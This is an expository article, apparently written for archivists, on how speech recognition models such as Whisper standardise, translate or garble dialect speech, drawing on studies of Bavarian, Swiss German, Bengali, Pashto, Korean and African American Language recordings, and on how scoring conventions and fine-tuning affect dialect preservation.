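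The model should be less likely to standardize a dialect word that has no close relative in the standard language. *Saar-Voice* (2026), which describes a collection of speech in the dialect of Saarbrücken, gives the example of *Grumbier*, "potato", for which Standard German has *Kartoffel*. *Kartoffel* is a common word, but it sounds too different from *Grumbier* for the model to choose it. The model is more likely to output common German words that resemble *Grumbier*, perhaps *krumm* and *Bier*, "crooked" and "beer". On this account, models should mostly translate dialect pronunciations correctly and garble dialect vocabulary.

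Developers can add to the imbalance when they clean their training data. Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes running a second recogniser over the training audio and discarding every sample where the result differed from the existing transcript by a WER of more than 30%. This removes bad transcripts, but it could also remove good dialect transcripts, because the output of a recogniser that normalises will differ from them. Alibaba also rebalanced its data to cover dialects better, and its model does well on many of them, but a team that applied only the filter might lose much of its dialect data without noticing.

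A CTC model doesn't use the words it has already written, but it can still pull unfamiliar speech towards a language from its training data. In *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models*, Yanuka, Giryes and Alper (2026) tested two models that output individual speech sounds instead of words, one of them a CTC model. They ran the models on field recordings of 43 languages absent from the training data, then applied a simple classifier to the models' internal numbers to find which training language each unfamiliar language resembled most. The closest match for Teop, a language of Papua New Guinea, was Thai.

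For each language, the team compared the third of recordings that most strongly matched a training language with the third that matched least. In the strongly matched recordings, the models recognised 5 or 6 percentage points fewer of the sounds that the training language lacks. They recognised slightly more of the sounds that the two languages share, so poor audio can't explain the drop. The effect is modest, but another experiment shows what causes it. The team shifted the models' internal numbers for speech in one language towards those typical of another. The models then missed 86% to 88% of the previously recognised sounds that only the first language has. A similar edit to Whisper changed the language of its transcript.

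These experiments didn't test dialects of a training language. But a Bavarian recording will presumably match German strongly, and strong matches were associated with the loss of sounds.

A more powerful language model doesn't necessarily make a recogniser less fair to people who speak a non-standard variety. Ginjala and colleagues compared error rates on about 26,000 recordings of people in the United States, from seven ethnic groups, reading the same set of sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate with all nine models. But their rate was 2.28 times the lowest group's with Granite-8B, which is built on a large language model, and 3.13 to 4.04 times the lowest with the three Whisper models. This evidence concerns pronunciation only, because speakers reading set sentences couldn't use dialect words or grammar that a model might replace.

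### From a respelled sound to a missing passage

Normalisation can mean anything from respelling a sound to leaving the dialect out altogether. Suppose a Bavarian speaker says *Mia, mia ham koane Erdepfe ned ghabt*, "We, we had no potatoes", with a false start. Each row of this invented example makes one more change:

| Change | Transcript |
|---|---|
| None | Mia, mia ham koane Erdepfe ned ghabt |
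| Standard spelling of dialect sounds | Wir, wir haben keine Erdäpfel nicht gehabt |
| Replaced word | Wir, wir haben keine Kartoffeln nicht gehabt |
| Changed grammar | Wir, wir haben keine Kartoffeln gehabt |
| Removed repetition | Wir haben keine Kartoffeln gehabt |
| Output in another language | We had no potatoes |
| Dropped passage | (nothing) |

Models don't make these changes in order, and one sentence often contains several of them. *Wir haben keine Kartoffeln gehabt* is good German and has the right meaning, but it has lost the regional word for potatoes, the double negative and the false start. The two versions with *nicht* keep more of the dialect, but they look like mistakes in Standard German. An archivist who corrected them to the standard would remove the dialect features that the model had kept.

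### Whisper on seven regions of Bavaria

The most detailed measurements of changed spelling, words and grammar come from *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation*, which provides two sets of reference transcripts for the Bavarian stories. The dataset, called Betthupferl, was created by Verena Blaschke and colleagues from the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk's stories for young children. Its dialect part has 3,257 sentences read by 19 professional speakers, with 32 to 37 minutes from each of Bavaria's seven administrative regions. The dialects belong to the Franconian, Bavarian and Alemannic groups. The dataset also includes half an hour of stories in Standard German for comparison.

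A native speaker of an Upper Bavarian dialect wrote both the dialect reference and the standard-language reference for each sentence. None of the dialects has a widely used spelling, so the dialect reference spells words roughly as they sound. On average, the two references for a sentence differ in 57% of words and 24% of characters.

Blaschke and colleagues tested several versions of Whisper and two families of CTC model, XLS-R and MMS, all with the language set to German. Whisper large-v3 did best. Against the Standard German references, it had a WER of 31% and a CER of 16% on the dialect stories, compared with 9% and 3% on the Standard German ones. The 31% measures how well Whisper translated the dialects into Standard German.

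Three native speakers of German, two of whom also speak a dialect, rated a sample of Whisper's output for the dialect stories. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave it 3.9 for preserving the meaning and 3.7 for fluency. These ratings don't measure how much of the dialect the transcripts preserve, though scores like these would satisfy many archives.

Whisper can standardize some dialect features in a sentence and keep others. In a story from Middle Franconia, a character orders everybody to spread out and search for Mathilda's coin, "or I'll show you what's what". Whisper changed *zach ich eich*, "I'll show you", to the standard *zeig ich euch*, but kept the dialect possessive in *der Mathilda ihr Geldstück*, literally "the Mathilda her coin", where the standard reference has *Mathildas Geldstück*. It also wrongly transcribed the verb for "spread out" as *Ausschwärmer*, "swarmers", and the verb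 for "search" as *Lesung*, "reading".

The team went through 305 sentences word by word, sorting the differences between the two references and checking what Whisper had done with each. The main results were:

| Difference between dialect and standard | Share of words | Whisper matches the standard | Another acceptable form | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 86% | 4% | 10% |
| Sound or ending | 47% | 75% | 5% | 20% |
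| Article before a name | 3% | 10% | 77% | 13% |
| Word choice | 2% | 8% | 30% | 63% |
| Verb construction | 1% | 13% | 23% | 63% |
| Word order | 1% | 0% | 82% | 18% |
| Possessive | under 1% | 0% | 57% | 43% |

Whisper gave the standard form for three-quarters of the words that differed only in sound or ending. When the dialect used a different word, Whisper found the standard equivalent only 8% of the time and made an error 63% of the time. Its normalisation is therefore a poor translation of the words that readers most need translated.

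Whisper often kept the dialect's word order or its use of an article before a name, and the team counted the result as acceptable because informal German allows it too. That may also be why these constructions survived, since Whisper is less likely to replace them if its training text contains plenty of examples. It may be more likely to remove a double negative, which Standard German doesn't allow.

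A linguist using Whisper's output could therefore get a roughly correct count of articles before names but a badly wrong count of dialect words. The percentages for the rarer differences are imprecise because, in a sample of about 4,200 words, perhaps 80 involved word choice, 40 involved word order and at most about 20 involved a possessive.

The CTC models' output was closer to the dialect references than to the standard ones. The larger XLS-R model had a character error rate of 26% against the dialect references and 33% against the standard ones, although its word error rates were nearly equal. Whisper's output was nearly always closer to the standard references.

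XLS-R was still a less accurate transcriber of dialect than Whisper large-v3, which had the lowest error rates of any model against both the dialect and the Standard German references. The two sets of references differ in about 24% of characters, so a flawless Standard German translation would score about as well against the dialect references as XLS-R did. XLS-R's output contains more of the dialect than Whisper's but also more mistakes, and an archive can't tell from a CER which of the two texts would be more useful.

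Old field recordings will probably be harder than Betthupferl. Its speakers are professionals reading from a script, and the stories are for small children.

### Dialect words in ten regions of Bangladesh

A word error rate can also hide how few dialect words a model gets right. In *Are ASR foundation models generalized enough to capture features of regional dialects*, Dipto, Hossain and colleagues (2025) counted how many dialect words a model transcribed exactly. They collected Ben-10, a dataset of 78 hours of mostly spontaneous speech from 394 people in ten regions of Bangladesh. For the count, a linguist picked out 5 to 10 sentences from each region, with about 50 dialect words in all.

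The first model was a version of Whisper that had won a speech recognition competition after other developers fine-tuned it on Standard Bengali. It got between 1.4% and 9% of the dialect words right, depending on the region, and between 15.6% and 53% after further fine-tuning on Ben-10.

In Tangail, whose dialect shares the most vocabulary with Standard Bengali, the first model had a word error rate (WER) of 49%. It seemed to get about half the words right, but it kept only 7.5% of the dialect words. Averaged over the ten regions, fine-tuning raised the share of dialect words kept from 4.5% to 32%, while WER fell only from 81% to 70%. An archive that compared the two models by WER alone would underestimate how much fine-tuning improved the transcription of dialect words.

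The first model often replaced a dialect word with a standard word that sounded similar, and sometimes it output nothing. Dipto and colleagues attribute this to its training on Standard Bengali, which gave it no vocabulary for the dialects. In one sentence from Habiganj it turned *khichudin*, "a few days", into *prithibir*, "of the world". Fine-tuning didn't eliminate these errors. The fine-tuned model still replaced the Sylheti *tainer*, a respectful word for "his" or "her", with *tai*, which means "so" in Standard Bengali.

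Many of the fine-tuned model's errors were less misleading than these. For instance, on the island of Sandwip it wrote *egere* for *eggere*, where the first model had output nothing. The team accepted only exact matches, so they counted both results as failures. The percentages therefore understate how much a reader who knows the dialect could recover.

With a sample of only 50 words, a result of 53% could easily be ten percentage points too high or too low, so the differences between regions are uncertain too. It isn't clear that the amount of training data explains these differences. Sylhet had the most training speech (13.5 hours) and the best result, but Barishal reached 40% with less than four hours and Kishoreganj only 15.6% with nearly eight.

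### Tidied speech, lost passages and the wrong script

Oral historians at the Korean Memories Project found that two transcription systems consistently normalised dialect, removed repetitions and hesitations, and restructured what people had said into a more coherent story (Wrigglesworth, 2026, *Between Speech and Text*). The project records South Koreans aged 80 and over who lived through Japanese colonial rule and the Korean War. It used fifty interviews to compare ClovaNote, which was made specifically for Korean, with TurboScribe, which is based on Whisper.

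This suggests that an archive can't avoid normalisation just by choosing software made for the language. ClovaNote is made for Korean, but software trained mainly on the standard language would have the same bias towards it. Wrigglesworth gives no error rates, so the study doesn't show how often each change occurred. She judges the transcripts good enough for indexing a large collection, but points out that oral historians treat pauses and speech patterns as evidence. If a woman starts a sentence about the war three times before she finishes it, a transcript without the false starts leaves out something a historian might want to know.

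When speakers switch between languages, a model can score well by transcribing only the main one correctly. Wong and colleagues tried eight versions of Whisper on their interview with a Chinese New Zealander, once with the language set to English and once with automatic detection. Large-v3 with automatic detection had the lowest WER, 12.1%, but they note that it was less accurate on the passages that weren't in English. If a tenth of the words in an interview were Chinese, a model could get all of them wrong and all the English right, and still have a WER of 10%.

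In one passage the speaker compares the Cantonese and Taishanese words for "bowl", which sound slightly different. An older version of Whisper wrote "Wan" for both, so the transcript loses the difference, and it wrote the English word "bowl" as "bull". It also turned the Taishanese for "thank you" into "or Dear". The turbo version, set to English, left out both the Cantonese and the Taishanese for "go to hell". It kept only the "you know" between them and some commas, which are the only sign that anything is missing.

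Automatic detection was also poor at identifying the languages. Six of the eight versions, including the one with the best score, labelled the recording as te reo Māori, New Zealand's Indigenous language. The speaker does use some Māori words, but such a label would be a poor guide to what a recording contains.

Naming the language in the settings doesn't guarantee output in that language. Pashto has 60 to 80 million speakers and is on Whisper's list of languages. For *Benchmarking Multilingual Speech Models on Pashto*, Rahman (2026) set the language to Pashto and ran seven versions of Whisper on 512 sentences read aloud. Pashto uses the Arabic alphabet with some extra letters, and Rahman counted an output as Pashto script only if it contained at least one letter specific to Pashto. No version produced Pashto script for more than 0.8% of the sentences.

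Whisper large-v3 wrote 99.2% of its outputs in the script of Arabic, Dari or Urdu, with none of Pashto's extra letters. It often replaced a Pashto letter with the nearest one those languages use, which erases distinctions between sounds that Pashto speakers make. The result would look like Pashto to an archivist who doesn't read any of these languages.

Three other models, MMS, SeamlessM4T and OmniASR, produced Pashto script for more than 93% of the same sentences. MMS and OmniASR are CTC models, but SeamlessM4T has a text-generating decoder like Whisper's, so this type of decoder doesn't always make a model fall back on a larger language. The training data probably matter more. Pashto has tens of millions of speakers, so this error can affect widely spoken languages too.

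### Normalisation as a service

Many readers prefer the standard text. According to *Saar-Voice*, most dialect speakers read the standard language fluently but are not very good at reading dialect, so a speaker's grandchildren may want the interview in Standard German. Standard text also makes a collection easier to search, because a search for *Kartoffel* won't find *Grumbier* in a dialect transcript. Blaschke and colleagues note that a major line of research on dialect speech aims at standard-language output, and that German dialect speakers have expressed interest in dialect output, standard output or both.

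Some developers now treat rewriting as part of transcription. In *From Transcription to Reformulation*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that a recording can have many valid transcripts, which they sort into four levels. The lowest is literal transcription, with every repetition and hesitation. The second adds punctuation and standard formatting. The third, which includes dialect normalisation, lets the model reword what the speaker said as long as the meaning stays the same. The highest covers summaries and other structured output. At every level the speech has to support the text, and they class anything that comes only from the model's learned language patterns as hallucination.

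This distinction helps an archive tell a fair translation from an invention. Writing *Kartoffel* for *Grumbier* would pass at the third level, while writing "New Zealand" for a Cantonese insult would fail at every level. The proposal's accompanying benchmark includes a test of translation from four Chinese dialects into standard written Mandarin.

Scores for this kind of output can rise while fidelity falls. Wang and colleagues had two language models rate meeting transcripts for fidelity, fluency and readability, and averaged the ratings. A conventional recogniser scored 4.16 out of 5 overall, and the team's own rewriting model scored 4.52. But one of the two raters, GPT-4o, gave the recogniser 4.86 for fidelity and the rewriting model 4.45. The rewriting model scored higher overall because two of the three ratings measure how well the text reads.

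Tencent faced the same choice with dialects that have no agreed spelling. Its *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a "translation-based approach" to writing them down, which gives the model more consistent text to learn from. Part of the model's training also rewards fluent output. People rated the model's transcripts of 13 groups of Chinese dialects for formatting and gave them two ratings for content. The strict rating required everything the model recognised to be correct, and the lenient one accepted different wording with the same meaning.

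Hy ASR 3.0 got 64.7% of transcripts right by the strict rating, 2.8 percentage points more than FunASR Flash, but it was 1 point behind by the lenient rating. An archive could therefore choose a different system depending on which rating it used. Even the strict rating may not show whether a transcript keeps the speaker's words, since a model that translates some dialects instead of transcribing them can presumably get full marks for a translation.

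According to the *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report*, users can instruct Alibaba's newest model either to keep dialect wording or to translate it into Mandarin. The report lists dialect documentation as a use for the first option. In Alibaba's own tests, the dialect setting had an average character error rate (CER) of 10.4% across 16 Chinese dialects, compared with 20.2% and 17.1% for two competitors. For the Wenzhou dialect, the CER was 19.2%, compared with more than 64% for both competitors, neither of which lists that dialect as supported. Most of these dialects have far more speakers and training data than an endangered one, but the results show that developers can turn off normalisation if they have suitable data.

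A separate setting removes hesitations and false starts. In Alibaba's ratings on a five-point scale, it raised readability from 2.53 to 3.44 and lowered faithfulness only from 3.51 to 3.44. That suits the minutes of a meeting, but someone studying how people hesitate would lose the data they need.

An archive can make good use of a standard-language text if it knows that it has one. It can't be sure of this with Whisper's output for Bavarian, which mixes standard spellings, dialect grammar and wrong words in the same sentence, whereas a deliberate translation makes one kind of change throughout. A reader who sees *der Mathilda ihr Geldstück* could reasonably conclude that the transcript preserves the dialect, and then assume that the speaker also said *zeig ich euch*.

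Turning dialect into the standard is also much easier than going back. Zaghouani (2026), in *The Generator-Eraser Paradox*, a set of guidelines for dialect collections, gives the example of Gulf Arabic *chinna*, which becomes *kinna* in a conventional spelling. The dialect's *ch* and *k* both become *k*, so nobody can tell from the standardised text which one the speaker used. Likewise, *Kartoffel* could stand for *Grumbier*, *Erdepfe* or *Kartoffel* itself. The paper reports no experiments, but this argument doesn't depend on any. Because of this loss, the paper recommends keeping the original dialect forms and adding any normalised version separately.

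If an archive has a model or a person that can transcribe the dialect, it should make the dialect transcript first and derive the standard text from it. Otherwise, a standard text is still useful for searching, as long as nobody quotes it as the speaker's words or counts grammatical forms in it.

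## Setting a transcription standard and choosing a model

An archive has to decide what its transcripts are for before it compares models, because their purpose determines what counts as an error. A standard text that suits one user can mislead another.

### What the transcript is for

A transcript used as a search index only needs to help listeners find the right minute of the right tape. Standard spelling helps, and tidied grammar does no harm. An invented word wastes a minute of someone's time, but a missing name is worse because nobody finds out that the search missed the recording.

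Models often get names and numbers wrong. Dolev, Lutz and Aepli (2024), in *Does Whisper Understand Swiss German?*, ran Whisper large-v3 on half an hour of mock clinical interviews. Whisper transcribed the Forchbahn, a railway line in Zurich, as *Furchtbahn* ("fear railway"). When a speaker said they got up at quarter past six, Whisper wrote 4.15.

A text for readers can also be in the standard language and leave out the hesitations, but it has to keep the meaning. One speaker in the same interviews said she usually eats something small in the evening because she isn't very hungry. Whisper changed "something small" to "something huge". The result is fluent German, so only a careful reader will notice that it makes no sense.

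A linguistic record has nearly the opposite needs. It has to keep dialect forms, even where a standard form would mean exactly the same thing. Gaps are acceptable if the transcriber marks them, as are odd spellings if they are consistent.

An archive that serves both families and linguists can keep a dialect text and a standard text, each matched to the audio segment by segment. This is most worthwhile when few speakers are left, because the dialect text, unlike the standard text, gets harder to make every year. Few archives have the resources to make a dialect text for every recording. A reasonable compromise is a machine-made standard text for the whole collection and a human dialect transcript for a small part of it. For a collection of 1,000 hours, transcribing 1% would take one person about ten weeks, at 40 hours of work per recorded hour.

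### A worked standard for African American Language

*A Meeting of Two Worlds* (Simmons, Hamilton and colleagues, 2025) describes how oral historians and linguists at the University of Florida agreed on rules for transcripts that both could use. The transcripts were for the Joel Buchanan Archive, a collection of more than 700 interviews with Black elders in Florida and the Gulf South. Many of the elders speak African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar but no agreed spelling. It has more than 30 million native speakers and is not endangered, but a transcriber who knows only standard English can easily "correct" it without noticing.

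The linguists found "there were so many of us today" in a transcript where the speaker had said "it was so many of us today". They had assumed that no trained transcriber would make such a change on purpose, but some oral history guides encourage it. One says that the transcript "should not embarrass the narrator" and that subjects and verbs should agree. Narrators also sometimes ask for a more polished text, and the Florida staff agree.

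The team's standard is mostly a list of changes that transcribers must not make. These are some of its examples, with the forbidden versions written out in full:

| The speaker says | Do not write |
|---|---|
| It's some coffee in the kitchen | There is some coffee in the kitchen |
| They walking too fast | They are walking too fast |
| She walk to the store | She walks to the store |
| She been running | She has been running |
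| They probably be up there laughing | They are probably up there laughing |
| I done pushed it | I pushed it |

Some of these changes alter the meaning as well as the grammar. A stressed *been* puts an event or the start of a habit in the distant past, so "We been adding cinnamon to the cookies" describes an old family tradition. "We have been adding cinnamon to the cookies" could describe a change the family made to the recipe last week.

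The standard keeps ordinary spelling. CORAAL, a large public collection of African American speech, spells stressed *been* as *bin*, but the Florida team writes *been* so that transcribers don't have to learn new spellings. This spelling doesn't show the stress, so the team marks grammatical features in a separate set of annotations.

The annotations also show how easily a rare form could disappear. In 220 interviews, trained student assistants marked 8,763 examples of seven features, but only 82 were the stressed *been*, about one for every three interviews. A transcriber who habitually added *has* could remove most of that evidence. Transcribers can also miss features of a variety close to their own. In a class exercise, students who mostly spoke General or Southern American English often overlooked missing forms of *be*, as in "They walking", although this was the second most common feature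 in the interviews.

A transcription standard should also forbid dialect spellings that don't reflect the speech, since they are as false as standard spellings that hide a dialect. For example, Frances Gage published a famous speech by the abolitionist Sojourner Truth with embellishments meant to suggest a Black dialect, although Truth was a native speaker of Dutch.

In Bavarian, the Florida compromise would give *Wir haben kein Geld nicht gehabt*, with standard spelling and dialect grammar. This keeps the double negative but loses the sound of *koa*, so each line needs a time stamp linking it to the audio. The compromise also depends on the dialect and the standard language sharing most of their words. For words they don't share, such as *Grumbier*, the archive needs its own list with one agreed spelling for each.

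An archive can use the same rules to test models. Someone transcribes a sample according to the rules, and the archive counts how many of the listed forms each model keeps. Word error rate (WER) can't replace this count, as the results for the Bengali dialects showed.

For first drafts, the team's linguists suggest CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper that writes down the fillers, stutters and false starts that the original often omits. These details help software match the text to the audio. But a model that keeps every "um" may still replace dialect grammar, so an archive has to test separately whether a model keeps these details and whether it preserves the grammar.

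### Transcription or translation

Dolev and colleagues point out that "speech recognition for Swiss German" can mean writing the dialect in a rough phonetic spelling, writing it in a more consistent spelling that resembles Standard German, or translating it into Standard German. Most systems are built to translate, because German-speaking Swiss speak dialect in almost all settings but write Standard German. Dolev and colleagues recommend Whisper, without adaptation, for users who want Standard German.

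Twenty-eight native speakers of German or Swiss German compared 119 of Whisper's sentences with the team's own translations and rated Whisper's 4.36 out of 5 for meaning and 4.39 for fluency. But the sentences are a poor guide to how Swiss Germans speak. The dialects have only one past tense, the perfect, which Whisper repeatedly changed to the preterite. For example, *Dänn bin i go dusche ggange*, "Then I went to shower", became *Ich ging duschen*. Whisper also dropped small words such as *halt* and *einfach*, which add little to the meaning but show how the speaker is presenting a point. Someone who mistook this text for a transcript could wrongly conclude that Swiss German has a preterite.

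A good translation can still contain invented text. In four of the 16 conversations, each about two minutes long, Whisper added something that nobody had said. It inserted "My wife, whom I loved so much" into a woman's account of her mother's death. These errors appeared when Whisper processed whole conversations. Whole conversations also had a lower WER than short clips (33% against 37%), so an archive that looked only at WER would choose to process whole conversations and miss this risk.

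A research team in South Tyrol, a largely German-speaking province of Italy, chose translation over dialect transcription. *South Tyrolean Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation* (2026) argues that a strict dialect transcript is of little or no use to the local community, which has no standard spelling for its dialect and wants its speech written in Standard German. The project has collected just over 13 hours of recordings matched to text. In exchange for automatic transcripts, local partners supply audio from their archives, which gives the team more material to train on.

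*Speech transcription from South Tyrolean Dialect to Standard German with Whisper* (Ducceschi and Franzini, 2025) reports that a heritage project already uses the model to translate archival film and sound on a large scale. The model scored 86 on BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference. That is very high for a translation, since two good translators rarely choose the same words, and the test sentences may have been easier than archive tapes. *Fine-Tuning South Tyrolean Dialect-to-Standard German ASR with AlpiLinK* (Franzini and Ducceschi, 2026) reports that the current model speeds up transcription considerably but still has trouble with dialect-specific forms and with names, which matter most for a search index.

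Even this team doesn't always use the word "translation". Eurac Research's *linguaXlab* page, which offers the model to archives and companies, describes it as "transcribing South Tyrolean dialectal speech into Standard German". If an archive copied this wording into its catalogue, readers would be unsure whether they had the speaker's words. The archive could avoid this by labelling the text "Standard German translation, made by machine from dialect speech".

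### How scoring conventions mislead

When the task is translation, a score depends heavily on whose translation serves as the reference. Dolev and colleagues give an example from the parliament of the canton of Bern, where a speaker says *und das isch schlächt*, "and that is bad". Whisper translated this perfectly as *Und das ist schlecht*. But the official minutes, used as the reference, leave out the "and", so Whisper's one extra word against a three-word reference gives it a WER of 33%.

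Akeret (2026), in *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR*, tried to measure how much of a Swiss German error rate comes from such differences. His fine-tuned Whisper model had a WER of 25.6% on 5,750 test sentences. He then wrote a program that sorted the outputs into four main groups:

| Group | Sentences |
|---|---|
| Correct | 1,493 |
| Right content, different wording | 2,211 |
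| Partly wrong | 1,805 |
| Wrong | 241 |

Counting only the errors in the partly wrong and wrong sentences gives an error rate of 13.8%. The program accepts, for example, *hat gemacht* for *machte* (both "did") and the Swiss spelling *grosse* for *große*. Akeret checked 60 outputs by hand and estimated that 40% of the sentences in the "partly wrong" group differed only in wording. Adjusting for this lowers the rate further, to 8.5%. The lowest of the three error rates for this output is a third of the highest.

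If the program sorts sentences well, 13.8% is a fair measure of how often the translation goes wrong, but sixty hand-checked outputs are thin evidence that it does. Akeret's comparison of this figure with other systems' published WERs of 17.1% and 17.5% is also unfair, because those are ordinary WERs and would presumably fall too if someone counted their errors as leniently.

Akeret argues that some systems do well in those published results because their training text follows the same patterns as the test text. In one experiment, he trained an ordinary Whisper model on the test sentences, with no other Swiss German, and its WER dropped to 13.9% on a sample of 200. This doesn't prove his point, since a model can memorise the test sentences. His suspicion is still useful, because an archive's tapes won't follow a benchmark's patterns, and a system's lead on the benchmark may disappear on those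 tapes.

Sometimes the scoring program removes the errors. Many researchers use the clean-up software that OpenAI wrote for scoring Whisper. For languages other than English, it substitutes spaces for punctuation and for every character that the Unicode standard classes as a "mark". Manohar, Pillai and Sherly found in *What is lost in Normalization?* (2024) that this deletes vowel signs in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Thai.

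Take the Hindi word for "of", which is *kā*, *kī* or *ke* depending on the gender and number of the noun that follows. In Hindi script the three differ only in the vowel sign. After the clean-up, all three are a bare *k*, and a model that gets the agreement wrong every time makes no errors. The clean-up also breaks long words into pieces, which increases the number of words in the reference and so lowers the rate further. Manohar and colleagues compared scores with and without it, using Whisper models fine-tuned for each language:

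| Language | Fall in WER after clean-up (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Finnish | 3.2 |
| English | 4.5 |
| Hindi | 10.7 |
| Tamil | 21.3 |
| Malayalam | 34.1 |

The software keeps Finnish *ä* because it combines the letter and its dots into a single Unicode character before deleting marks. Dialect spellings are more likely to lose their marks. Linguists often write a nasal open *o* as *ɔ̃*, which has no single character, so the software would delete the tilde and with it the distinction between the nasal and oral vowels. An archive can check how its own spellings are affected in a minute by running one line of its transcripts through the clean-up and reading the result.

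### CTC model or text-generating decoder

An archive might choose a CTC model because readers can often see its errors and its output may stay closer to the dialect, as it did for the Bavarian stories in *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation*. Models with a text-generating decoder usually make fewer errors, but most comparisons are between models that also differ in size and training data, so the decoder may not be the only reason.

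*WaxalNet* (Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of the decoder. It used recordings of people describing pictures in 19 African languages. The models came from Meta's Omnilingual ASR family, in which a CTC decoder and a text-generating decoder can share the same encoder. After fine-tuning on 25 to 190 hours per language, the CTC version had an average WER of 35.0% and the text-generating version 31.5%. The text-generating version did better on 18 of the 19 languages.

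The CTC model also got stuck in a loop, repeating itself, in only 0.01% of its clips, compared with 0.6% for a small Whisper model and 1.2% for the smallest. In one Soga recording, Whisper repeated *emiti* more than 100 times. A CTC model can't loop without end because it outputs at most one label per slice of audio. Native speakers who reviewed the CTC model's output found that its typical mistakes were near-misses, such as *ka cato* for the Acholi *kacato*.

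These results favour the text-generating decoder more than the earlier evidence on Whisper did. But the references were in the languages themselves, and the study didn't test for the main danger for dialects, which is that a decoder replaces a dialect with its standard language. One accident in the study suggests that the danger remains. Whisper has no language marker for Luganda, and when the team fine-tuned a small version on Luganda without one, it produced long runs of English for 124 of 638 clips.

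Processing time and memory may determine which version a small archive chooses. On a single processor thread, the text-generating version takes four to five hours per hour of audio and needs 10.5 gigabytes of memory, while the CTC version takes about 15 minutes and needs 3.2 gigabytes. For 1,000 hours of tape, the text-generating version would take roughly six months and the CTC version ten days. A graphics card would shorten both times, but some archives can't send restricted recordings to a rented one.

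A text-generating decoder is the better first choice for a search index or a reading text. For a linguistic record that nobody has time to check line by line, a CTC model is safer even if it makes more errors, because readers are more likely to notice an error like *ka cato* than a wrong but fluent standard word.

### What it means for a model to support a language

The number of languages a developer advertises for a model is a poor guide to its accuracy. Whisper's list includes four of the 19 languages in the *WaxalNet* test: Amharic, Lingala, Malagasy and Shona. Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 78% on Lingala and between 101% and 117% on the other three. Those three scores are worse than a blank page's, which would be 100% because every missing word counts as a deletion.

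Omnilingual ASR has a much longer list, of more than 1,600 languages. Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Omnilingual ASR* how they chose the languages, which helps an archive judge what to expect. They mostly counted a language if it had its own code in ISO 639-3, an international catalogue of languages, but they listed a few varieties separately, such as two kinds of Romansh. They also required an established writing system in frequent use and gave extinct languages low priority.

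Those rules suit a general product but work against endangered dialects. A dialect often has no language code of its own, so it falls under the code for a larger language, whose training recordings may come from elsewhere. It often has no established spelling either. The Creole of New Orleans would fail every rule. Even if a model lists Louisiana Creole, the archive still has to ask whose speech the developers recorded and how they spelled it.

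Language labels on training data can also be wrong. Keren and colleagues asked speakers to check samples from 206 languages in recordings that Meta had commissioned, and found the wrong language code for 20 of them. Each sample had at most five recordings, so this doesn't mean that a tenth of the data was mislabelled. The training set described in the Whisper paper supposedly had 9,000 hours of Welsh speech with English translations, more than for French or Spanish. Radford and colleagues found that most of it was captioned English speech that the language-identification software had mistaken for Welsh. The captions were also in English.

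Olufemi and colleagues report that the largest Omnilingual ASR model, with no extra training, had an average WER of 52.3% on the 19 African languages. The rate ranged from 22% for Malagasy to 85% for Wolaytta, an Ethiopian language. The pretraining data included all 19 languages, so the rate could easily be higher for a dialect that is new to the model.

Keren and colleagues also offer a version that adapts to a new language from a few transcribed examples supplied with the recording. This would suit an archive with one elderly speaker and only a few hours for transcription. Olufemi and colleagues tried it with ten examples for each of seven languages. WER was on average 19 percentage points higher than after fine-tuning on the language. The ordinary large model, with no examples, did slightly better than this version on four of the seven languages, but the examples helped a lot with Acholi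 (46% against 61%) and Wolaytta (72% against 85%). Examples seem most worth trying where the ordinary model does badly.

Occasionally a model is good enough without fine-tuning. On Lingala, an MMS model with no further training had a WER of 29.5%, slightly better than every fine-tuned model tested. An archive can find out whether this is true for its own recordings only by trying several models on them.

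### Fine-tuning, and what the model learns from it

*A Fine-tuned ASR Model for Historical American Dialect Recordings* (Coats, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence on old tapes. Fieldworkers made the recordings between 1969 and 1983 for a dialect survey of the southern United States, and linguists later transcribed 344 hours of them. Coats fine-tuned six sizes of Whisper on these transcripts. Word error rate fell by 37% on average, and for large-v3 it fell from 18.5% to 11.8%. The fine-tuned small model, about a sixth the size of large-v3, reached 14.3%, which is better than large-v3 without fine-tuning.

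The transcripts kept dialect grammar and hesitations, and the fine-tuned model learned to keep them too. One man says "that's about all I growed was cotton and corn, that's all I grew". The original Whisper changed *growed* to *grew*, while the fine-tuned model kept both forms. In another clip, the original transcribed the answer "Iodine" as "I don't", and the fine-tuned model transcribed it correctly.

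Archives should expect smaller gains on new speakers, because Coats divided the recordings into training and test sets by segment, so the same person can appear in both. In Coats's test on African American speech from CORAAL, the WER of large-v3 fell by only 17%, from 23.0% to 19.1%. On people from the South reading sentences aloud, it rose from 5.1% to 6.5%. Some of the improvement on the survey tapes must also come from learning the transcribers' habits, such as writing down every "um", which is useful to linguists but isn't the same as recognizing words more accurately.

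Fine-tuning works by lowering a quantity called the loss, which for each clip is

loss = −log P(reference transcript | audio)

The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to whatever the transcriber wrote. Suppose the training clips include 100 in which somebody says *koa*, and the transcribers wrote the standard *kein* in 80 of them and *koa* in 20. If the model gives *kein* the probability q and *koa* the rest, the total loss for this word is

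−80 log q − 20 log(1 − q)

This is smallest when q = 0.8, so a well-trained model gives *kein* a probability of 80%. But when it transcribes a new tape, it normally outputs the likelier word, and so it outputs *kein* every time. Transcripts that are 80% normalised can therefore produce a model that normalises almost completely. (The calculation assumes that nothing in a clip tells the model which transcriber worked on it.)

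If an archive fine-tunes a model on its old, tidied transcripts, the model will learn to tidy too, and a minority of careful transcribers won't help much. Ten hours of training data that follow one written standard are better than fifty that follow several, at least if the aim is a linguistic record. The Florida team faced this problem with "there were so many of us", and edited existing transcripts to fit the new rules before training on them.

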